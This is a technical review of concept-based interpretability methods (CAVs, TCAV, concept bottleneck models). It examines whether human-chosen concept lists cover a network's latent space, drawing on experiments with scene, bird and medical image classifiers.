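# Do human-chosen concept directions represent a neural network's latent space?

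## Concept directions and what it means for them to cover a latent space

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a neural network computes, using words that people already use, such as "stripes", "wheel" or "microaneurysm". Researchers tie each word to a direction in a trained network's internal activity, then measure how the output changes along that direction. Somebody has to choose the words, and even if each one works well, together they may leave out most of what the network represents.

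### Activations, layers and latent space

A network processes an input in layers of units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. For one photograph, a layer with d units yields d numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional space. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, describes these activations as a vector in latent space.

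*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) splits the network at the chosen layer and writes it as f(x) = g(h(x)). Here h maps an input x to its latent vector h(x), and g maps that vector to a score for each class. Each layer has its own latent space, so a statement about concepts in one may not hold in another.

Individual coordinates of a latent space are poor candidates for concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, describes individual neurons as polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several kinds of feature. Concept methods therefore use directions, which combine many neurons. This choice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a high-level concept as a vector, that the vectors of several concepts add up, and that a vector's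 length indicates how strongly its concept is present. The weak version of the hypothesis covers some concepts, and the strong version covers all of them. The review cites work that refutes the strong version for some models, and it counts the success of linear classifiers on activations as support for the weak version. If the strong version is false for a network, some of the network's concepts have no single direction.

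### How to make a concept direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for finding a concept direction. To find one for "striped", an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, which together form the probe dataset. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and records the latent vector a for each photograph. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to find a vector v and a number b such that v · a + b is positive for striped photographs and negative for random ones. The points where v · a + b equals zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The vector v is normal (at right angles) to that boundary and points towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues call v a concept activation vector, or CAV.

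Making a concept vector takes little data. Kim and colleagues made some of their vectors from 30 pictures found with an image search engine, and Wenkmann and Garreau count about 50 examples for a typical concept in Broden, an image collection with concept labels. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report in *Explaining Explainability* that the classifiers are typically 80–95% accurate. The vector also depends on which random photographs the analyst used, though Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, its variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of random examples.

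### The TCAV score

With a vector for stripes in hand, the analyst can ask whether the network's "zebra" score depends on it. Take one zebra photograph, move its latent vector a tiny step along v, and watch whether the zebra score goes up. The rate of change is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

Here gₖ is the score for class k, and its gradient ∇gₖ lists how fast that score changes with each activation. The TCAV score (the letters stand for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's inputs for which the derivative is positive:

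TCAV = (inputs x in class k with S(x) > 0) ÷ (all inputs in class k)

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a score near 1 as a push towards the class, near 0 as a push away from it, and near 0.5 as no consistent effect. The score uses only the sign of the derivative, so a photograph whose zebra score barely changes counts as much as one whose zebra score changes a lot.

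Any set of photographs, even a meaningless one, yields a vector, and any vector yields a score. To guard against meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random photographs, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In their zebra experiments, "dotted" scored high at one layer but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

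They also tested the score in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores for "caption" and "image" closely matched the drop in accuracy. This is decent evidence that the score works for a concept somebody has thought to test. They had built both cues into the data themselves, so their list of concepts could hardly omit one.

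### Where the concepts come from

Outside such experiments, people draw their concepts from a few sources. The easiest is existing labelled data. Kim and colleagues took colours, textures and objects from existing image collections. Another is professional knowledge. For a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4, they used the signs doctors use to grade it, such as microaneurysms and laser scars. A third is an analyst's suspicion about the network. Earlier work had linked the class "ping-pong ball" to people of a particular race in the images, so Kim and colleagues tested concepts for race, and they found a similar link between "female" and "apron".

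All of these routes reflect the interests of people before they reflect anything about the network. A label exists because an annotator once had a use for it, and a doctor's sign belongs to the way doctors make a diagnosis, which the network may not share. (Räuker and colleagues also describe the opposite route, in which researchers find directions first and work out afterwards what they encode.)

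The scores themselves can't show that an important concept is missing. The formula for S(x) contains only the gradient and one vector, so "striped" gets the same score whether the analyst tests it alone or beside fifty other concepts. The scores also don't add up to a fixed total, so there is no shortfall to reveal a missing concept. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the main one remains undiscovered.

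An omitted concept might still leave an indirect trace, because a network that relies on it will have different gradients. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) looked for such a trace in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag to the hand radiographs of every child in the "pre-puberty" class and trained a network on the altered set to predict bone age. They counted a network as reliant on a planted signal if adding that signal to other images moved them into the chosen class more than 85% of the time. TCAV detected the tag when it was on the concept list. It also detected a planted pattern of stripes, but struggled with a blurred background even when they tested for blur. The researchers then left the planted signal off the list and compared the remaining concepts' scores with those from a clean network. A statistical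 test found no significant difference between the two sets of scores.

That negative result does not prove that the scores were identical. But the researchers had a clean network for comparison, which someone who inherits a single trained model does not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for all types of explainer and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts. Even so, a method that can sometimes detect an omission still falls short of listing what the analyst left out.

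### Three meanings of "representative"

Suppose an analyst has m concept vectors for one layer and claims that they represent the layer's latent space. The claim might be about variance, the output or names, and each version needs its own evidence.

Variance is the geometric reading. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) defines a concept subspace as the span of a set of basis vectors, that is, all the points one can reach by adding multiples of them. The same construction works for a whole list of concepts. The projection of a latent vector a onto the subspace is the point of the subspace nearest to a. If the m vectors are linearly independent and form the columns of a matrix V, the projection is Pa, with P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and the remainder a − Pa stands at right angles to every concept on the list. Write ā for the average latent vector. Then

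variance coverage = average of ‖P(a − ā)‖² ÷ average of ‖a − ā‖²

with both averages over the same inputs. Where concept vectors overlap, as those of correlated concepts do, the projection counts the shared part only once. A coverage figure also needs a baseline. Directions drawn at random cover m/d of the variance on average, and any d independent directions cover all of it, whatever they mean.

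The claim about output concerns what the network does with its latent vectors. The test is to keep only the m concept scores v · a for each latent vector and try to recover the network's answer from them. Output completeness measures how well this works, and Yeh and colleagues define a formal score for it in which chance performance is zero. A concept can do badly on this test even if a linear classifier easily finds it in the activations. Räuker and colleagues make the general point that a successful probe, meaning a small classifier trained on activations, does not show that the network uses the information.

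Naming the directions raises two further doubts. The first is whether a direction encodes the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the example pictures of CEOs included suits and ties. Nicolson and colleagues show more generally that a vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red", and that changing the negative examples can change what a vector means. The second doubt is whether people have words for what the listed concepts leave out. Formulas for how much variance the concepts explain, or how well they recover the network's outputs, can't settle either doubt. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their theorems concern how well concepts recover outputs,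 and they leave semantic meaning to a separate evaluation.

### A latent space with two coordinates

A direction can account for most of the variance in a latent space without affecting the network's output. Suppose the latent space has two coordinates, a₁ and a₂, which vary independently around zero. a₁ has variance 9 and a₂ has variance 1, so a₁ accounts for 90% of the total variance. The network puts an input in class A when a₂ is positive and in class B when a₂ is negative, and half the inputs fall in each class.

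A single concept along the first coordinate, v = (1, 0), has a variance coverage of 90%. But a₂ determines the class, and a₁ is independent of a₂. Knowing a₁ therefore leaves the two classes equally likely, so output completeness is zero. A single concept along the second coordinate, v = (0, 1), has a variance coverage of only 10% but recovers the class every time. These results don't depend on which coordinate has a familiar name, such as "brightness", and which has none.

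The TCAV score does not solve the first analyst's problem. Suppose the score for class A is a₂, so its gradient is (0, 1) everywhere, and the analyst's vector tilts slightly off the first axis, to about (0.995, 0.1). The derivative along this vector is 0.1 for every input, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum. Variance coverage is 89%. Yet if both coordinates follow a normal distribution, the best guess at the class from this concept's score alone is right about 51% of the time. If the tilt came from sampling noise, it would change sign between training runs and the significance test would catch it, but the test would not catch a stable tilt.

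Trained networks can look much like this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) that was trained to output two features of a binary input, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). Its outputs for both were perfect on inputs it had not seen. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the task required both equally. These percentages come from regressing the activations on each feature's value, so they measure label-explained variance, which is calculated from labels, rather than variance coverage, which is calculated from vectors. The same warning applies to both measures, since either would make the hard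 feature look negligible.

Lampinen and colleagues trace the gap partly to learning order, because features that a network learns first tend to account for more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also represent a nonlinear feature in several forms that are not linearly equivalent, which spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, but similar biases appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, the types used in most language and image models.

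A concept set can miss much of the latent space and still lose little of the output. Kůr and colleagues prove that the output error is at most the error in rebuilding the latent vectors, multiplied by a constant for how strongly the rest of the network can amplify a change. So a concept set that rebuilds the latent vectors exactly is also complete for the output. When the rebuilding is inexact, the output error can be well below the bound. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it was about a quarter of the bound when the latent vectors were taken just before the final layer, and about a tenth when they were taken from an earlier point in the network. This was partly because the concepts mostly missed directions that have little effect on the output. The size of what a concept set misses is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to its importance. The second analyst above discards 90% of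 the variance without affecting the output, while the first loses the output entirely by discarding 10%.

### The case for testing one concept at a time

A good reply to these objections is that many users of TCAV never wanted a representative list of concepts. Kim and colleagues present the method as a way to test hypotheses, and they acknowledge that an interpretation may fail to explain some aspects of a network and cannot cover every human concept. Users can test whether the "apron" score rises with "female" without knowing what else the network represents.

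Adebayo and colleagues also provide some evidence for this view. They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Among people who weren't warned about possible shortcuts, no explanation method led to a clear rejection of the faulty models. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV users rejected them, with a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. On this view, a concept list doesn't need to cover the latent space, as long as people who read the scores make claims only about the concepts tested.

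## Scene classifiers explained with different concept lists

An explanation built from human-chosen concepts depends on the photographs that define the concepts as well as on the network. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured the effect of the photographs in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), a preprint later published at the computer-vision conference CVPR. They used a ResNet18, a small image classifier trained on the Places365 dataset to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained this network with two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

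### One network, two explanations

The simplest method fits a logistic regression for each scene class to predict the network's answer from the labelled objects in the picture, with a penalty that keeps the number of objects small. For "hockey arena", the objects with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k labels, but plaything and road with Pascal labels. For "corn field", ADE20k gave field, plant, sky and streetlight, while Pascal gave tire, sky, dog, water and signboard, so an analyst who had only Pascal might suspect that the network uses dogs to recognise corn fields.

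Differences between the datasets probably explain some of this. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed with little of the room around it, whereas ADE20k shows whole bedrooms.

A similar disagreement appeared with NetDissect, which labels single neurons with the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets (the paper's appendix counts 69). One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron that responds to several concepts could correctly receive different labels, but only 7 of the appendix's 69 neurons responded strongly to both of the concepts they were labeled with.

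For TCAV, they chose 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal, and fitted one vector per concept from each dataset. They compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. The layer has 512 dimensions, where the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.04 away from zero, so these pairs were barely closer than chance. Yet each vector worked well on its own dataset, where an image with the concept scored higher than an image without it about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. If the network has a single direction for "box" or "rock", at most one of the two vectors can be close to it.

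Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the network any explanation based on these images could recover. They replaced only the network's final layer and trained the new one to reproduce the original answers using just the probe images. The new layer matched 75.7% of the answers on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. The original weights would have matched all of them, so the shortfall comes from the probe images, which were too few or too unlike the training photographs. Object labels carry less information than the full latent vectors, so an explanation based on labels would usually do worse. The researchers recommend probe images that resemble the training data, but they acknowledge that few large collections have concept labels.

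### Are the concepts simpler than the classes?

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises the fixtures and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this can be right only if the fixtures are easier to learn than the room. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept from the features of another ResNet18, trained on ImageNet. They scored concepts and classes by normalised average precision, which corrects for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a standard collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

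These medians include many concepts that no explanation would use, so the researchers also looked at the five concepts that another method, interpretable basis decomposition, ranked highest for each of ten randomly chosen scenes. For every scene, at least one of the five was harder to learn than the scene itself, and by the paper's figures 36 of the 50 concepts were. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

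The comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts. The scene scores come from a network trained end to end on scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers on fixed features, some with only slightly more than ten positive examples. A low score may reflect scarce labels rather than a concept that is hard for the network. Features from a Places365 network gave similar results, so the choice of ImageNet probably doesn't explain the low scores. Whatever the cause, if the "bathtub" vector can't reliably detect bathtubs, a large weight on it is still poor evidence that bathtubs matter to the scene classifier.

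### The limit of 32 concepts

Concept lists were often long. NetDissect used all 1,197 labelled concepts in Broden, and interpretable basis decomposition used 660. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find out how many concepts a person can handle.

Each participant saw photographs, ticked the listed concepts that were present, and watched the explanation scores of four classes update as they ticked. They then guessed which class the network had chosen. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would lead to the right answer. A comparison group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class.

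| Explanation | Participants | Time per image | Concepts recognised | Network's answer recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 s | none shown | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the share of images for which the network's class scored highest based on the participant's ticks. Results varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points in every group.

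In a second task, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the network's predictions each one got right. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers concluded from these results that the useful limit is 32 concepts or fewer.

I would treat that number as a rough guide. Nobody in the study had to recognise more than 32 concepts, so it couldn't have detected a sudden failure beyond that point. Recognition fell most between 8 and 16 concepts, and how often participants recovered the network's answer hardly changed. The participants also had little experience with machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that a developer looking for a fault might tolerate a longer list.

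Even a rough limit on the number of concepts restricts how much of the layer they can cover. In a layer with 512 dimensions, 32 random directions would cover 6.25% of the variance on average. Well-placed concept vectors could cover much more, but the researchers did not measure this, so we don't know how much variance 32 concepts would miss in their network. Complete coverage could take as many as 512 concepts, far more than anyone could read.

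The limit applies to how many concepts a person reads at one time, so a partial solution is to keep a large pool of concepts and show only a few in each explanation. A short explanation still leaves some of the classifier's behavior unexplained, and readers need to know how much. The second task gave participants one measure of this, the share of predictions that each explanation got right.

### A bad list or a bad direction

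The hockey arena and the 32 pairs of vectors show different problems. If an explanation of a hockey arena lacks "ice rink", the concept list is incomplete, and adding the concept fixes it. The paired vectors had the same names in both datasets, so a missing name can't explain their disagreement. Either at least one vector in each pair was a bad estimate, or the network had no single direction for the concept. Adding concepts fixes neither problem. A bad direction also makes any coverage figure computed from it unreliable, because the figure then measures the coverage of something other than the named concept.

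Wenkmann and Garreau found in 2025 that concept vectors vary less between training runs when the analyst supplies more examples of the concept. Even with more examples, the TCAV score can stay noisy, because it counts the signs of derivatives, and a derivative near zero easily changes sign. A stable vector can also point in the wrong direction.

### Entangled and location-dependent directions

Nicolson and colleagues studied wrong directions with Elements, a set of artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object. They trained three networks on different versions. In the first version, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small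 one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated vectors for the same concept. That network had no reason to represent the two separately. (Even the small overlap in the second network gave "red" a misleadingly high TCAV score for striped triangles.)

A concept vector can encode position in the same way. If the example pictures show stripes only on the left, the result is a vector for "stripes on the left". A convolutional layer has a set of activations for each position in the image, so Nicolson and colleagues detect this by mapping the length of the part of the concept vector that belongs to each position. An even map suggests that position doesn't matter. They also used position-specific vectors to test the network. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for left-hand stripes scored high, while those for right-hand stripes often did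 no better than random vectors.

They recommend fitting vectors at several layers, comparing related concepts by cosine similarity, and drawing the position maps. They tried these checks on a ResNet50 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as negatives, the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%. In the TCAV scores, irregular features counted towards malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. But the better-performing vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", perhaps because both used the same negative images. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors could support meaningful scores.

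The checks helped more with possible shortcuts in the photographs. The vector for "dark borders" responded mainly to the top edge, so Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the example images and refitted it. Accuracy improved, but the map changed little. "Ruler" appeared to have a positive influence on the diagnosis in one layer and a negative influence in another, and the accuracies gave no reason to prefer either layer.

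These checks find entangled vectors but don't separate them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a training penalty that pushes concept vectors towards right angles with each other while keeping each one pointed at its concept. Its test cases include "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in photographs of men. In two image networks, removing one concept with the adjusted vectors had less effect on correlated concepts. However, the method partly assumes that concept directions are at right angles, so it could misdescribe a network that uses overlapping directions for two concepts.

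### Distortion from the classifier

Concept vectors can be inaccurate even when the examples are good. The usual concept vector is the weight vector of a classifier trained to separate two groups of images. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that the direction that best separates the groups can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

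Suppose a timestamp on a photograph raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second alone. Lighting changes both activations together, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. A good classifier subtracts some of the second activation from the first, because this cancels much of the variation from lighting. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average latent vectors with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance within each group, the best linear weights for normally distributed groups are proportional to

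w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (1, 0), which is exactly the change that the timestamp causes. The classifier's weight vector w is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from that direction. A TCAV score based on w would therefore combine the effect of a timestamp with an effect of lighting.

To fix this, Pahde and colleagues use the difference in averages, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻, which they call a pattern-based vector. They tested it on pairs of images that differed only in one concept, so the difference between the two latent vectors gave the true direction. Pattern-based vectors lay closer to the true direction than classifier-based ones in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and on three datasets, but the classifier-based vectors were better at identifying which images contained the concept.

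The choice of vector mattered when the researchers used it to repair a network. They added timestamps to some melanoma images so that VGG16 would learn them as a shortcut, then retrained the network with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp vector. With a timestamp in every test image, accuracy was 28% before the repair, 37% after a repair with the best classifier-based vector, and 69% with the pattern-based one. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%. The benefit was far smaller on a vision transformer, where the pattern-based vector reached 73% and the best alternative 72%. For real band-aids in the photographs, all methods gave similar accuracy.

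So the difference in averages is suited to studying what happens when a concept is added, but a classifier is still better for detecting one. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the image regions behind a prediction, builds its concept vectors from differences in averages. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared the methods on 148 concepts and found that the vectors were almost identical with 10 training examples but differed with 50. It also collected images that classifier-based vectors wrongly accepted. These images suggested that sky contributed to the "building" vector, and roads and buildings to the "car" vector. Removing the direction shared by such false positives usually gave clearer pictures of what the vector encoded.

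Using averages doesn't separate correlated concepts, though. If every striped example is also red, the difference in averages contains both stripes and redness. Pahde and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

### Concepts that one vector cannot hold

Better fitting can't help if a concept has no single direction. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, a straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but no line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones. A linear classifier therefore misses the concept of stripes, even though the latent space separates striped animals quite clearly into two clusters.

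They address this by replacing the vector with a region marked out by a classifier with a curved boundary. Instead of the TCAV score, they report the share of a class's examples whose latent vectors fall inside the region. They compared both scores with the share of each class's examples that human annotators had labelled with the concept. The correlations for the region score were 1.00 on handwritten digits, 0.99 on heartbeat recordings and 0.86 on birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

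That test favours regions by design. The region score measures whether a concept is present in the latent space, which is also what the annotators recorded, whereas TCAV measures whether the output responds to the concept. A network could group striped animals in a distinct region and still ignore stripes when it chooses a class. Coverage is also harder to define for regions, because the projection formula for variance coverage needs vectors.

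Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, object that even representing concepts as regions assumes clean boundaries, while a network's representations of "car" and "truck" may overlap. Their method fits a separate vector to each image, weighting the layer's channels so that the weighted sum separates the car from its background. When they clustered these vectors, the cars fell into near, middle-distance and distant groups in several networks, and they used each group's average as the vector for that sub-concept. Fitting a single vector to as few as 50–100 images averaged out the smaller groups.

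Mikriukov and colleagues tested the method on six networks and three datasets, and reported that it outlines concepts about as well as methods with one vector per concept. In a trial on 950 images, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines was typically 0.6–0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. One transformer, SWIN, did much worse in its early layers, where up to 97% of the fits failed. These scores come from the same images that the vectors were fitted to, so they show that the layer contains the information, but not that a vector works on new images. The researchers also set the cut-offs for the distance groups by hand, so what counts as a sub-concept still depends partly on human choice. Splitting "car" into three vectors also takes up three of the 32 places on a readable list.

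## Bird classifiers with concepts missing from the list

An analyst who fits concept vectors to a trained scene classifier can't easily tell how much the list of concepts leaves out. This is easier to measure in concept bottleneck models, because their designers choose the concepts before training and make the network compute its answer from them alone. One layer's latent space then has one coordinate for each listed concept and no others. Researchers can delete some of the concepts, retrain the model and see what changes, usually with photographs of birds.

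### A latent space made of concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced this two-part design. The concept predictor g turns a photograph x into a score for each concept, usually between 0 and 1. The label predictor f predicts the species from these scores alone, so the model's output is f(g(x)). Designers can train the two parts jointly, or train the label predictor independently on the true concept values.

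The standard test is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators recorded 312 visual attributes for each photograph, and researchers usually keep 112 of them, in 28 groups such as wing colour. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that researchers usually take a majority vote within each species and give every photograph of that species the same labels. A bird can therefore be labelled as having black wings in a photograph where its wings aren't visible.

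These shared labels make the list of 112 concepts complete by construction, because each species has its own profile of concept values. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier identifies every species correctly when given the true values. Real birds of the same species vary, however, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that results based on these labels are optimistic.

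### What makes a list incomplete

A list is incomplete for a task when the concept values do not determine the label. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this condition as

p(y | c) ≠ p(y | c, x)

Here c stands for the concept values, y for the species and x for the photograph. The inequality means that the photograph still carries information about the species for someone who already knows every listed concept. The condition depends on the task, since a list that can't separate 200 species may still separate ducks from hummingbirds. (It concerns the true labels, whereas output completeness concerns a trained model's own answers.)

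Researchers create an incomplete version of CUB by keeping 7 of the 28 concept groups at random. This leaves 22 concepts, so some species now have the same concept profile. Marcou and colleagues trained a linear classifier that is right 84.9% of the time when given the true values of the 22 concepts. They also tested a hard bottleneck, which passes only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor. Its accuracy was 69.6% with 112 concepts and 47.9% with 22.

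So deleting the concepts lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points when the remaining values are correct, and by 22 points when the model has to predict them. Redundancy may explain the difference. With 112 concepts, a mistake about the wings affects accuracy less because many other concepts still indicate the right species.

### How a score carries a missing concept

Many bottleneck models use soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1 and so can carry information about more than their own concept. Suppose we remove "hooked beak" from the list but keep "black wings". Two equally common species both have black wings, but only species A has a hooked beak. The true value of "black wings" is 1 for both, so a classifier given only a perfect yes-or-no answer would identify the species correctly half the time.

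The concept predictor receives the whole photograph, though, including the beak. Suppose it learns to score "black wings" at 0.95 for species A and 0.85 for species B. Both scores round to 1, so the model's concept accuracy is still perfect. But the score now leaks the shape of the beak, so a label predictor can identify every bird by outputting A for scores above 0.9 and B for scores below it.

Joint training encourages this leak because it lowers the total penalty, unless the concept penalty has a much larger weight. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is minus the natural logarithm of its score, which is 0.05 at 0.95 and 0.16 at 0.85. Giving species B the lower score therefore adds about 0.06 to the average concept penalty, but the penalty for naming the wrong species can fall from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, almost to zero.

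*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c stands for the yes-or-no concept values and ĉ for the soft scores. H measures the uncertainty about the species that remains for someone who knows the values after the bar. In the example, the yes-or-no value leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

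Experiments with deliberately useless concepts produce the same effect. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial datasets whose concepts contain no information about the label. Models with soft scores still achieved high accuracy, while models with hard values dropped to about 50%, as they should. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used photographs of clothing and only eight concepts. A linear classifier given the true concept values reached 60% accuracy, but an ordinary soft bottleneck reached 91.2%.

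On CUB, Almudévar and colleagues listed the concepts from twelve randomly chosen groups and treated the rest as deleted. They estimated how much could be learned about the deleted attributes from the model's latent vector, beyond what the listed concepts implied. On average, knowing the vector reduced the uncertainty about a deleted attribute by 3.8%. An ordinary network trained without any concepts had almost the same accuracy, and its latent vector also reduced the uncertainty by 3.8%, so the bottleneck had not filtered out the deleted attributes at all.

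They attribute this to training, which requires each coordinate to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. They add a penalty for the part of each coordinate that its concept can't predict. On CUB, the strongest penalty reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. The leakage estimates vary by about one percentage point between runs, so the CUB result is weak evidence that the penalty works. The effect is much clearer on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, where the penalty cut leakage from 18.1% to zero. Accuracy there fell from 100% to 30.1% because almost all of the model's success had come from information outside its concept list.

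An older remedy for leakage is to use hard concept values. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes an earlier recommendation to combine them with independent training, which lowers accuracy because the model's two parts can't adapt to each other. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that even this combination may not stop all leakage.

### Correcting a concept

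A bottleneck model lets a person overrule a concept score and see how the answer changes, which researchers call an intervention. On CUB, they usually correct a whole group of concepts at once, such as all the wing colours. With the complete concept list, the original concept bottleneck models became substantially more accurate, but only after researchers corrected several groups. Corrections helped most when the designers had trained the label predictor independently.

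Leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. In the earlier example, suppose a person confirms that a bird of species B has black wings and raises the score from 0.85 to 1. The label predictor then outputs A. If the person does this for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the highest accuracy possible from "black wings" alone. Kalampalikis and colleagues found this pattern in the clothing data, where corrections lowered the soft bottleneck's accuracy to the 60% level.

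*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared many leaky designs on both versions of CUB. With all 112 concepts, corrections made every design more accurate, though some only slightly. With 22 concepts, corrections had no effect on several designs or made them worse. Other designs still improved, so leakage alone does not explain the failures.

Espinosa Zarlenga attributes the difference between the two groups to whether the model had been trained with corrected concepts. The proposed remedy adds an intervention loss, which is the usual penalty for naming the wrong species, computed after replacing every concept score with its true value. The model can then keep its extra information, but it is also trained to name the right species when somebody corrects the concepts.

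### Residual pathways

If the label predictor needs information missing from the concept list, designers can explicitly add inputs to carry it. In a hybrid bottleneck model, the label predictor uses both the concept scores and extra coordinates with no assigned meaning. These extra coordinates are called a residual pathway or side-channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested a hybrid with 22 concepts and 500 residual coordinates, trained with the intervention loss. It identified the right species in 73.3% of photographs, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without a residual. The two models' concept scores were almost equally good. They ranked birds with a concept above birds without it 93.7% of the time in the hybrid and 93.9% in the bottleneck, where chance would be 50%.

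That similarity is also the problem for a reader. Both models display the same 22 concepts with about the same reliability, and nothing in the display reveals that one of them has 500 further inputs to its decision. Kalampalikis and colleagues propose a measure for this, called Concept Channel Importance:

CCI = φ_c ÷ (φ_c + φ_y)

Here φ_c and φ_y estimate how much the concepts and the side-channel each contribute to predictive performance. When CCI is near 0, the model makes little use of its concepts, so correcting them has little effect. The researchers raise CCI by switching off the whole side-channel at random during training, and recommend a value above 0.5.

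Their side-channel seemed to carry information that the concept list omitted. In the clothing data, its outputs varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts, which the eight concepts couldn't distinguish, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they could. Adding the side-channel raised accuracy on this data from 57.1% to 92.4%. On the version of CUB with a complete concept list, it raised accuracy only from 71.1% to 72.9%.

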